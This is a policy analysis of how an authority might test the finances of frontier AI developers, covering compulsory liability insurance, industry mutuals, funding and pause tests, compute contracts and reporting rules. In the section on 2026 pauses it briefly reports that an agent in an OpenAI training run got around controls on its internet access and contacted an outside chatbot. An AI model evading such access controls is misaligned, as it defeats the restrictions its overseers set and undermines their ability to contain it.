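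Reddy argues on a personal blog that this gives each operator a stake in the others' safety. He thinks it partly explains why the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose members send experts to inspect each other's plants. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion article by a member of INPO's advisory board, emphasises instead that the industry set up INPO after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when companies realised that one bad operator could destroy public confidence in all of them.

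The second explanation probably matters more. At the time, an operator could be charged only $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident, and claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the first layer. No operator has ever had to pay under the second layer. If a shared fund is meant to make AI developers police each other, the payments should be large enough to matter to them, because the nuclear example doesn't show that small ones work.

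The accident also showed that the owner needed money to make its own plant safe. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, far more than the owner's property insurance covered. In 1980 the operators formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the firms it insures. It now covers damage to the plants and the cost of long shutdowns, while ANI covers harm to outsiders. Federal rules require about $1.1 billion of property cover for each site, and the money must go first to stabilising and decontaminating the reactor.

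Both insurers try to prevent accidents. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium according to an engineering rating. NEIL takes INPO's assessments into account. Trout gives insurers much of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. But the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to insurance.

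The liability cap has always been controversial because the public bears the cost of the worst accidents while operators keep the profits. Japan had no cap, so the owner of the Fukushima plant was liable for all the damage from the 2011 disaster. It could not pay, and the Japanese government had to advance the money. Compensation has passed ¥10 trillion, about four times what the whole American scheme could provide. Removing a cap puts all of an operator's assets at risk but does not give it more money to pay claims.

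The nuclear scheme also depends on having many members. With only five large reactors, payments after an accident would total about $0.8 billion instead of $15.8 billion. Frontier AI, with a handful of leading developers, is closer to the nuclear industry of 1957, when there were too few operators to insure each other and the government provided most of the money.

### How rocket launches are covered

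The rule for commercial space launches suits a training licence better in one respect, because the amount of cover is set for each licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates a maximum probable loss, and the company must buy insurance for that amount or show that it could pay from its own funds. The law caps the requirement at $500 million for harm to third parties, or less if insurers don't offer that much at a reasonable price.

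The calculation leaves out very unlikely accidents. For harm to outsiders, the FAA counts only losses with a probability of at least one in 10 million. Suppose a launch has a one in 10,000 chance of debris doing $5 million of damage to boats, a one in 2 million chance of it doing $150 million of damage to a town, and a one in 50 million chance of it hitting a chemical plant and doing $3 billion of damage. In this simplified case, the company would need $150 million of cover, because the chemical plant accident is too unlikely to count.

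If claims exceed the cover, the government has promised to ask Congress to pay the excess, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or close to $4 billion today. The company is liable for claims beyond that. The government has never had to pay.

The FAA can estimate these probabilities because engineers know how rockets break up, where the debris falls and how many people live there. Nobody has a comparable way to predict what an AI system will do, and most of the harm could happen long after the training run, when customers or criminals are using the system. Like the FAA, the authority could set an amount for each applicant, but it would have to base that amount on loss scenarios instead of probabilities.

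Insurers may be able to help write those scenarios. The federal government has for years required them to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, proposes that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The estimates would still be guesses, but an authority could see how far several insurers disagreed about the same event.

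### Trout's broad and narrow mandates

Trout thinks compulsory insurance could make AI developers safer, but only if lawmakers write the requirement carefully. He compares two versions.

| | The broad mandate he rejects | The narrow mandate he favours |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must insure** | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| **What it covers** | Many kinds of harm, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophic risks |
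| **Amount** | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| **Exclusions** | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude named dangers, such as failures of critical infrastructure or biological weapons |
| **Who can provide it** | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects insurers to compete for a new market by charging too little and learn about the risk mostly by waiting for claims. He expects them to exclude catastrophes if the law allows it, and the largest companies to use a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one firm it covers. A captive can hold money for victims, but no outsider has capital at risk, so there is no independent check on the developer. He also thinks small accidents need less attention, because customers avoid unreliable products and existing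 insurance covers most of those claims.

The narrow mandate focuses on harm that the market doesn't discourage, but insurers may not sell the cover it requires. From conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered. That is at least 20 times the rate for ANI's cover on a nuclear reactor. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million, so a mandate for that much would stop the training of frontier models.

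Trout proposes pushing the industry into forming a mutual insurer. Members would pay premiums based on their size and risk and get back any surplus. If developers refused, the government could force insurance companies to provide cover jointly, as ANI's members do by choice. Trout calls the mutual the carrot and forced cover the stick, because he expects forced cover to cost developers more.

### The proposals for a mutual insurer

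Shipowners have insured each other against third-party claims for about 170 years, through clubs that now cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* uses an older example, the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. A fireproof house also protects its neighbours, so its owner gains only part of the benefit, while a mutual that insures the whole street gains nearly all of it. Trout applies the same reasoning to safety research, which one developer pays for and all can use.

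In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist made the case for a mutual to a wider audience in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare. They think courts are too slow to govern frontier AI, and that most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers when an expert investigation of what went wrong is needed. Their mutual would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research, with the members' own money at stake.

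Dattani and Kvist, who used to work at Anthropic, helped found the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Trout is a research fellow there, though he did his research before joining. The company works on insurance for AI risks, so it would probably benefit from a rule that made such insurance compulsory. The argument should still be judged on its merits, and Trout is open about how much could go wrong.

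The mutual would be difficult to staff. Trout suggests that developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear operators do. According to the Los Angeles Times article, AI companies are unlikely to part with their key people or risk exposing trade secrets, but enough capable engineers care about safety to staff such a body if the pay is good. An engineer from one developer would have to inspect the unreleased models of a direct rival, whereas nuclear plants in different regions rarely compete for the same customers.

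A small mutual may also be less independent than Trout hopes. He points out that no single member would control its board, but five members that all want cheap cover could agree to underprice it. Requiring a high financial rating would make this harder. A mutual could also raise competition law concerns, but Trout thinks existing law would shield it from most antitrust claims, provided it didn't refuse members arbitrarily, and that the government could help by signalling its approval.

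Other proposals would make developers share the risk. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier developers jointly responsible for damages that one of them couldn't pay. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, and they might set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for frequent, smaller losses and a federal guarantee for the largest ones. Reserving the pool for rare, large losses, as the nuclear pool does, seems a better use of the developers' money, because ordinary insurance handles frequent, smaller losses reasonably well.

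### The lessons of cyber insurance

The critics base their case mainly on insurance against cyberattacks, the existing market closest to AI insurance. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, concluded in 2025 that insurers were unlikely to price AI cover in a way that made developers safer. Cyber insurers have found it hard to tell a well-protected company from a badly protected one, so their premiums have depended heavily on the company's size and industry. They resemble the insurer that can't observe care in the table of the imaginary developer.

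Insurers can also reduce what they pay without reducing harm. After cyberattacks, some have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose in court, but also less likely to fix the problem. Trout acknowledges this and recommends disclosure rules and strict liability to address it. He adds that under a negligence rule, a mutual that insured the whole industry might try to keep safety standards low, because courts judge negligence largely by what the rest of the industry does.

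Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz argued more broadly in 2022 that an insurer can't easily profit from paying to develop a better safety practice, because a competitor can offer the newly safer customer a lower premium. A mutual that covered every frontier developer would face no such competitor. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective, so they and Trout disagree less about a well-designed mutual than about insurance in general.

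Trout replies that cyber insurers have learned. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and most require basic protections, such as a second login step, before they will sell a policy. Even in 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused billions of dollars of insured losses, cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of the premiums they collected. He also cites nuclear insurers, whose early estimate of about one serious reactor incident in every 400 years of operation turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years.

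The cyber figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a market can be profitable by excluding the largest losses. When the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property insurance, several insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war because Russia was behind it. Merck won in the New Jersey courts but settled only in January 2024, more than six years after the attack, and an accident victim might not be able to wait that long. Trout also acknowledges that the loss figures don't show whether insurers priced individual customers correctly.

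The nuclear estimate is more impressive, but reactors change slowly and an inspector can return to the same plant for 40 years, whereas an AI developer may replace its main model several times a year. Trout responds that insurers can cheaply and repeatedly try to make an AI model misbehave, which nobody can do with a live reactor. Such tests would work best if the policy gave the insurer access to unreleased models, because a developer's own agents can cause damage while they are still being tested.

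### What developers could buy in 2026

The insurance market is a long way from offering billions of dollars of cover. Anthropic told investors in its registration statement that its existing insurance might not cover all its potential liabilities, and that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes the company's description of the market for AI insurance as "nascent and evolving".

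Its warning matches what insurers say. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the German company Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, which is half a percent of a $10 billion requirement. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some people in the industry want the US government to guarantee part of the risk.

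Ordinary insurers are excluding AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked state regulators for permission to leave AI claims out of standard business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions in filings across 49 states by mid-2026.

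Insurers worry more about thousands of claims at once than about one large claim. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. But if a fault in a widely used model harmed thousands of its business customers on the same day, insurers would have to pay all of them at once. According to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025), the insurer Mosaic also complains that it is hard to establish who is liable when nobody can explain what a model did.

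Most of these exclusions apply to the policies of businesses that use AI, whereas a training licence would concern the developer's own policy. These exclusions still matter to the developer because if a hospital's insurer refuses to pay for damage done by an AI agent, the hospital and its patients have more reason to sue the company that trained the model.

Specialised AI policies can also have large gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude systems their owner can't explain. Since Anthropic says developers can't fully control what their models do, the second exclusion might rule out every frontier model. An authority would have to read the policy as well as the certificate, because a policy for the required amount could still cover very little.

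*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a CSIS analysis, proposes four government interventions to build up the American market for AI insurance. Allen sees insurance as a way to speed up AI adoption, because businesses are more willing to use a system if an insurer will pay for its mistakes. Compulsory cover for catastrophes has a different purpose and would make frontier training more expensive. The two could still help each other, since insurers that had learned to assess models for ordinary customers would be better prepared to assess developers.

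### A $10 billion requirement held alone, insured or shared

Suppose an authority requires each of five developers to have $10 billion available for victims. Each developer has an independent 1 percent chance a year of causing an accident that costs exactly that much. Money held in reserve earns 4 percent a year in government bonds, but the developer's owners could earn 10 percent elsewhere, so holding it costs them 6 percent a year. The insurance column uses Trout's range of 6 to 10 percent, although he heard those rates for much smaller amounts and nobody offers cover this large.

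| For each developer ($bn) | Own capital | Insurance | Equal pool of five | First 4 from own capital, then a pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money set aside | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Yearly cost of setting it aside | 0.60 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Average yearly payments for accidents | 0.10 | Included in the premium | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Yearly premium | 0 | 0.60–1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total yearly cost** | **0.70** | **0.60–1.00** | **0.22** | **0.41** |
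| Loss to a developer that causes an accident | 10 | Any deductible, and higher premiums later | 2 | 5.2 |

Insurance is cheaper than capital only if the premium is below 7 percent of the cover, which is near the bottom of Trout's range. An insurer that covers only one developer has to hold nearly the full $10 billion itself, and its owners want a return on that money too. Insurance is cheap when the same capital backs many risks that are unlikely to cause losses at the same time, as with the 100,000 homes in the earlier example. But a developer that could never raise $10 billion might still be able to pay a premium.

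The equal pool is the cheapest because the same $10 billion protects the victims of all five developers. If accidents are independent, the chance that two developers have one in the same year is only about one in 1,000. Independence is doubtful, because developers copy each other's methods and criminals might use several models in one attack. The equal pool also weakens the incentive to be careful, since a developer that causes $10 billion of damage loses only $2 billion.

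In the last column, the developer at fault pays the first $4 billion, and all five share the remaining $6 billion. This costs about 40 percent less than holding the full amount alone, and a careless developer still loses $5.2 billion. The nuclear scheme works in roughly the same way, but the first layer here is much larger to make up for the small number of members.

The developers could cut the cost further by promising to pay after an accident, as nuclear operators do, instead of setting money aside beforehand. This would be dangerous because all five are in the same business and could lose money at the same time. By May 2012, a little over a year after the Fukushima accident, Japan had shut down every reactor in the country, so even operators that had done nothing wrong lost their nuclear income. A serious AI accident could likewise lead governments to halt training everywhere and investors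 to sell shares in every developer, just as the developers had to pay into the pool. The authority should therefore require cash or a bank's letter of credit for most of the pool.

Anthropic could meet any of the four versions, since even $10 billion is less than 8 percent of the $131.8 billion it held at the end of September. The imaginary start-up that spends $1.5 billion a year would struggle to meet any of them. If its requirement were $1 billion, a premium at Trout's rates would cost $60 million to $100 million a year, or 4 to 7 percent of its budget. It could probably afford that, but Trout expects insurers to sell no more than $500 million of cover, about half the requirement. The start-up would need a mutual or a government guarantee for the rest, or would have to hold the money itself.

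## Testing whether a developer can pay for a run and for stopping it

Capital, insurance and shared funds would provide money for victims after an accident. They would not pay the security team of a developer that runs out of money halfway through a training run, or the computing bills of one that stops a run because the model looks dangerous. A licensing authority would need a separate test of whether a developer could cover these costs, and it could base the test on the developer's earnings or on the money it holds.

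### Why a profit rule would fit badly

A rule modelled on the earnings rating for banks would require a developer to make a profit before the authority granted it a training licence. This would keep out nearly every young developer, because they all pay to train a model before they can sell it. Even Anthropic has made a net loss every year since its founding in 2021, according to Hindustan Times.

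The result would also depend on the quarter. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, so it would have passed in June and failed in September, although it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments on both dates. The loss was due to a charge for matching employees' donations, which has no bearing on whether Anthropic can finish a training run safely. Without that charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

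A profit rule could also push developers to release models sooner. Suppose a developer earns 250 a quarter and spends 300, and a new model would add 80 of revenue. If it releases the model at the start of the quarter, it makes a profit of 30 and keeps its licence. If it delays the release by three months because its testers ask for more time, it loses 50 and fails the test. Under a rule that required 500 in liquid assets instead, a developer with 600 could delay the release, finish the quarter with 550 and still pass.

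The argument for looking at earnings is that a profitable developer doesn't depend on investors, who may leave after an accident. But most of the evidence about a young developer's future earnings is its own forecasts, which can vary enormously. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* calculates that Anthropic would take in about $200 billion over the next four quarters if revenue kept growing at 47 percent a quarter, and $68 billion if it didn't grow. An authority could use the forecasts to judge how well the managers understand their business, but it should count only revenue that the developer already receives, minus an allowance for customers who leave.

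### Funding rules in other industries

Several licensed industries have rules about funding that don't require a profit.

A 2008 EU law requires a new airline to show that it can meet its actual and potential obligations for its first 24 months of operations, under realistic assumptions. It must also be able to pay its fixed and operating costs for the first three months without any income from flying. After that, the national authority must suspend or revoke the licence if it is no longer satisfied that the airline can meet its obligations for the next 12 months. It can instead grant a temporary licence of up to a year while the airline reorganises its finances, provided safety is not at risk.

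The test is weakest where the authority decides what counts as funding. Air Berlin, Germany's second-largest airline, lost money for years and relied on its biggest shareholder, Etihad. In April 2017 Etihad promised in a letter to support it for at least 18 months. Etihad stopped paying that August, Air Berlin filed for insolvency within days, and the German government lent it €150 million to keep it flying for a few more weeks. An authority should therefore count a developer's funding as committed only if it is money in the developer's account or a contract that a court would enforce even after bad news.

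Clearing houses, which complete financial trades when a buyer or seller defaults, have to keep running through a crisis. International principles that central banks and securities regulators agreed in 2012 require them to hold liquid net assets worth at least six months of operating costs, funded by equity and kept separate from the money that covers a member's default. Without the equity requirement, a firm could borrow six months of cash from a lender that could ask for it back in the second month.

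In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long required a company applying to build a reactor to show reasonable assurance that it will have the money to cover the estimated construction cost. A company that can't recover its costs through regulated electricity prices must, when it applies for an operating licence, estimate its annual operating costs for the first five years and name the sources of funds. The commission's staff also consider whether the company could pay its fixed costs during an outage of about six months. Owners separately build up a decommissioning fund, normally in a trust they don't control. The construction test depends on an estimate that can be badly wrong. In 2017 the owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned two unfinished reactors after spending about $9 billion.

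Britain tightened its rules for household energy suppliers after about 30 of them failed when gas prices rose in 2021 and 2022. Many had promised customers a fixed price without buying enough energy in advance. In 2019 the regulator, Ofgem, had begun testing applicants' funding for their first 12 months, but many of the suppliers that failed were already licensed. Moving the failed suppliers' customers to other suppliers cost about £2.7 billion, or £94 per household, not counting Bulb, the largest failure, which the government kept running. Since March 2025 Ofgem has set a capital target of £115 for each household that buys both gas and electricity. A supplier below the target can keep trading, but it must agree a plan to rebuild its capital and faces limits on paying out money and taking on customers.

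Frontier AI developers have bought computing that they have not yet sold, while the energy suppliers had sold energy before buying it. A sharp change in demand or prices can ruin either kind of company.

| Licensed business | What it must be able to fund | Period |
|---|---|---|
| New EU airline | All obligations, and costs with no income | 24 months, and 3 months |
| Clearing house | Operating costs, from liquid assets backed by equity | At least 6 months |
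| American nuclear operator | Construction or operating costs, plus decommissioning | Construction period, or first 5 years |
| British energy supplier | A capital target for each customer | Continuous |

### Three tests for a developer

These rules suggest three tests. A funding test would check that the developer has the money to finish the run and the associated safety work. A survival test would check that it can operate for a set number of months without new investment. A pause test would check that it can stop the run partway through and still pay its bills.

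Suppose the start-up from the earlier examples, which has no sales and spends $1.5 billion a year, has $2.0 billion in cash and plans a 12-month project.

| Planned cost | $ million |
|---|---|
| Computing for the run and experiments | 600 |
| Staff and research | 700 |
| Testing, security and guarding the weights | 200 |
| **Total** | **1,500** |

The authority might add 25 percent to the funding test for overruns, because runs crash and developers repeat experiments. The start-up then needs $1,875 million and passes. The safety budget should include guarding the weights for some time after the run, when a start-up is most likely to be short of money.

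A 12-month period seems reasonable for the survival test, since many developers raise money about once a year. The start-up has no revenue, so it needs the full $1,500 million, and it passes again.

For the pause test, suppose the start-up stops halfway through the project for six months and then finishes it. The pause adds $450 million in staff and safety costs and $300 million for reserved but unused computing. This brings the total to $2,250 million, and the start-up fails the test by $250 million. If its supplier agreed to suspend the computing bill during a pause, the start-up would need $1,950 million and would pass.

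The three tests overlap, so the authority should require the largest of the amounts instead of adding them together. It should not count money that the start-up has to keep for victims, because a pause might follow an accident. With the $1 billion minimum suggested earlier for harm to third parties, the start-up would need $3.25 billion in total unless it had insurance.

The authority also has to check that the developer's access to computing will last as long as its funding. If a supplier can cancel on 90 days' notice, a six-month run on its chips isn't secure, however much cash the developer has.

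A strict cash minimum could hasten a developer's collapse. If the authority withdrew the licence as soon as the developer had 11 months of cash left, investors would expect the withdrawal and would not invest. The airline and energy rules avoid this by leaving a gap between a warning and a closure. A developer that failed a test could keep serving its customers but not start another run.

### Anthropic's contracts in a twelve-month pause

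Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month when all the capacity is running. At that rate, Anthropic would pay $37 billion during a 12-month pause, which is 28 percent of the $131.8 billion it held at the end of September, or about 16 percent of the $237 billion it would have after its share sales.

The $37 billion is a ceiling. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), the initial periods during which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. Either company can then leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, the contracts would end around the end of April and the end of June. A pause that began in January 2027 would therefore cost at most about $19 billion in SpaceXAI fees, and one that began after the initial periods would cost about $9 billion. But Anthropic would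 lose the capacity and might not get it back when it wanted to resume. Infobae also mentions an unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts, according to which the contract would not run beyond the middle of 2027.

Anthropic's other large contracts are harder to leave. In the September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic described about 80 percent of its planned spending as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. For Google, Amazon and Microsoft, the table spreads the totals in Anthropic's later public filings evenly over each contract's term, though actual payments will start lower and rise. Microsoft's total, for example, had risen from $31.4 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion in the later filings.

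| Supplier | Cost over 12 months ($bn) | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 37.2 | 90 days' notice, after the initial periods |
| Google | 16.5 | None known; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | 11.0 | None known; similar terms on shortfalls |
| Microsoft | 6.8 | Only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't correct it |

The largest monthly bill is the easiest to end. The shortfall terms may also be more lenient than they appear. If Google compares actual and promised spending only when the contract ends in 2033, Anthropic could pause for three months and catch up later at no extra cost. If Google compares them every year, Anthropic would have to pay for the unused months. CNA also lists $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, which neither side can cancel except after a default.

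The next table tests the whole company, starting from the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027. Those commitments may already include some of SpaceXAI's $37 billion in fees, so one column adds none of the fees and the next adds all of them. Revenue starts at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. The calculation deducts 19% of revenue for partner fees and marketing, in line with Tom's Hardware's estimates, and $6 billion a year for staff and other costs, slightly more than the first-half accounts imply.

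| Revenue during the year | Cash used ($bn) | Cash used with SpaceXAI added ($bn) | Left of $237bn in the worse case ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 22 | 59 | 178 |
| Falls by half | 49 | 86 | 151 |
| Falls by 80 percent | 66 | 103 | 134 |
| Stops completely | 77 | 114 | 123 |

Anthropic passes even in the last row. Without the share sales, it would still have had about $18 billion left. It would use the cash in the first row whenever its revenue stopped growing while its commitments rose, so that row is not really a cost of pausing. The table leaves out the interest on Anthropic's savings, which Muppidi and Hirsch put at more than $1 billion for the first half of 2026.

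The position worsens after the first year, as payments then average about $117 billion a year. The $237 billion would last about two years with no revenue, or roughly four if revenue stayed at $68 billion. A test covering only the next 12 months would miss most of this, so the authority should also see the payments due in each later year.

Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends on use while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it warned that slower growth could therefore strain its liquidity and make it more likely to default on its financing agreements. After a default, a lender may be able to demand early repayment or withdraw unused credit, so the pause test should not count a credit line that the lender could cancel after an accident or a suspension.

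### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Several developers stopped some of their work in 2026, but none is known to have published what it cost.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. In this stage, a model practises tasks and is scored on the results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused the other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. By the end of the month, it had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to Reuters.

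Anthropic halted its outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, halting all of this work would have idled about $460 million of computing every two weeks. The cost would have been lower if Anthropic had used some of the idle chips to serve customers, since it was short of capacity for them.

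Suspending a product usually costs more than suspending training, because sales stop. Hindustan Times reports that the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted several weeks and ended in early July. Much of it therefore fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled. Either customers switched to its other models or they came back quickly.

These pauses were short, mostly partial, and made by some of the richest companies in the industry. They show that a large developer can stop for a few weeks without financial trouble, but they are poor evidence about a six-month stop or about a start-up. The FRONTIER Act's provisional and final suspension orders could last 135 days before the first renewal, which makes six months a sensible length for the pause test. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an adviser on AI standards proposes a shorter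 exercise for company boards. Before approving a launch, the board would ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills continue and what happens to cash and pay. He presents the 90 days as a stress test, not a universal standard.

### Why purchase commitments make pausing expensive

Suppose a developer's next model will bring in 150 a month and needs computing that costs 100 a month. If the developer rents the computing month by month, each month of delay loses 150 in revenue but saves 100 in computing, for a net cost of 50. If it has already committed to pay for the computing, each month of delay costs the full 150. A developer with purchase commitments therefore has to be much more worried about a model before a delay looks worthwhile, even if it has plenty of cash.

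Losing customers adds to the cost of stopping. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic would probably not lose all of that revenue if it suspended a new model, because customers can often move to an older one. But the article also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months. If a developer paused alone for six months, its customers could by then have a free model as good as its own. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them.

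That problem is smaller if all developers pause together, since no rival gets ahead. But each developer could lose more cash, because it could not rent its idle computers to competitors that had also stopped.

### Pressure from shareholders

The Common Dreams article argues that selling shares to the public will make pauses harder. Listed companies usually give investors quarterly forecasts, and a pause could mean missing them. The article also predicts that once pension and index funds own the shares, tens of millions of households will have a stake in opposing any slowdown.

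Anthropic's legal structure protects its managers from some shareholder pressure. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and with the company's stated public benefit. A trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the board, and the founders control most other votes, so public shareholders can't vote out directors for ordering a pause.

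Shareholders can still sell their shares, and the share price matters to a company that will need to raise more money. If Anthropic raised $100 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it would have to issue new shares equal to about 7 percent of the existing ones. If a pause halved its value, it would have to issue about 13 percent. Its staff also own shares that they can sell only at certain times. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* counts about 23 possible dates or events that would release shares for sale, so the people who advise on a pause may often be close to a date on which they could sell.

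However, the listing also brought in much of the money that would pay for a pause. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, in a week when technology shares were falling. The roughly $105 billion from the share sales covers more than 90 percent of the amount in the worst row of the table above. A smaller, unlisted developer would avoid the quarterly forecasts, but its private investors might press just as hard for a release before the money ran out.

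### A stop reserve, limits on contracts or pause clauses

An authority could make pausing more affordable by requiring a developer to hold a reserve, limiting the contracts it signs, or requiring that its contracts allow a pause.

A stop reserve is money that the developer can use only to get through a pause. In the worst row of the table, a six-month pause would cost Anthropic about $57 billion, and the start-up's pause would cost $750 million. At the 6 percent yearly cost used for the insurance comparison, Anthropic's reserve would cost $3.4 billion a year. The money could sit in a trust, as nuclear decommissioning funds do, so that the developer couldn't spend it on chips. The authority would have to make clear that a developer may use the reserve during a pause. In March 2020 many banks were reluctant to use their liquid reserves, although regulators encouraged them to, partly because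 they feared looking weak.

A reserve enables a developer to pause but gives it little incentive to do so. In the example above, the developer still loses 150 a month by pausing, and the reserve only ensures that it can pay its bills while it waits. A reserve is most useful when a government orders the pause, or when a developer wants to stop but couldn't otherwise afford to.

Limits on non-cancellable contracts would reduce the loss itself. An authority could, for instance, forbid a developer from owing more over the next four years than it holds in liquid assets. Anthropic would fail this test by a wide margin because it has $451.6 billion of commitments due before the end of 2030. A limit covering only the next 12 months would not affect it, since the $70.7 billion it owes in that period is less than a third of its liquid assets.

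A strict limit on long contracts would be costly. Data-centre owners borrow against these contracts, and without them the owners would build less or charge more. Developers would also have to rent more at short notice, which contributed to Anthropic's third-quarter loss. The limit would favour Google, which owns its data centres and so has less need for such contracts. Google's computers would also stand idle in a pause, but a rule about contracts wouldn't cover them.

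A pause clause would suspend payments, or extend the contract by the length of the pause, when a developer stopped for safety reasons. The Common Dreams article proposes a licence that includes an authority to pause. Take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity, could not override that authority. The article also calls for the Securities and Exchange Commission to make Anthropic disclose whether its computing contracts allow a safety pause without a penalty. Disclosure would be easy and useful in any case.

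The clause moves the cost of a pause to the supplier and its lenders, who would charge for the risk. They could reduce that cost by renting out the idle capacity, which would be easy if computing were as scarce as in 2026 but difficult if an accident had stopped the whole industry. Extending the contract costs them less than cancelling payments, because they eventually receive the full amount.

The hardest part of writing a pause clause is deciding what triggers it. A developer with falling sales has an incentive to call its troubles a safety pause and stop paying. Limiting the clause to government-ordered halts would prevent this, but it would not have covered the voluntary training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. An independent evaluator could confirm that a voluntary pause has a real safety reason, and the clause could cap such pauses at, say, three months a year.

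The best combination is probably a six-month stop reserve with pause clauses in every new computing contract. The clauses would reduce the reserve, as they did for the start-up, which would give developers a reason to negotiate them. They would not cover existing contracts, and some of Anthropic's run to 2045. The US Constitution restricts state laws that impair contracts, so a state licence could do little about these. Congress has more freedom to change them, though suppliers would probably sue for compensation.

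## Supervising the developer and closing it down

A developer's finances can change a great deal during the 12 months that a funding test covers. Anthropic, for example, went from an operating profit to an operating loss within one quarter. After granting a licence, the authority would therefore need regular reports, responses it had fixed in advance, and a plan for closing the developer down if those responses failed.

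### Reports and audits

American banks send their supervisors detailed accounts every quarter. Stockbrokers must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within 24 hours if their net capital falls below 120 percent of the minimum, and on the same day if it falls below the minimum. A developer could report on a similar timetable.

| When | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Every month | Liquid assets, spending, and a cash forecast for the next 12 months |
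| Every quarter | Accounts, purchase commitments and leases by supplier and year, loans and their collateral, insurance in force |
| Every year | Audited accounts, an updated loss scenario, an updated wind-down plan |
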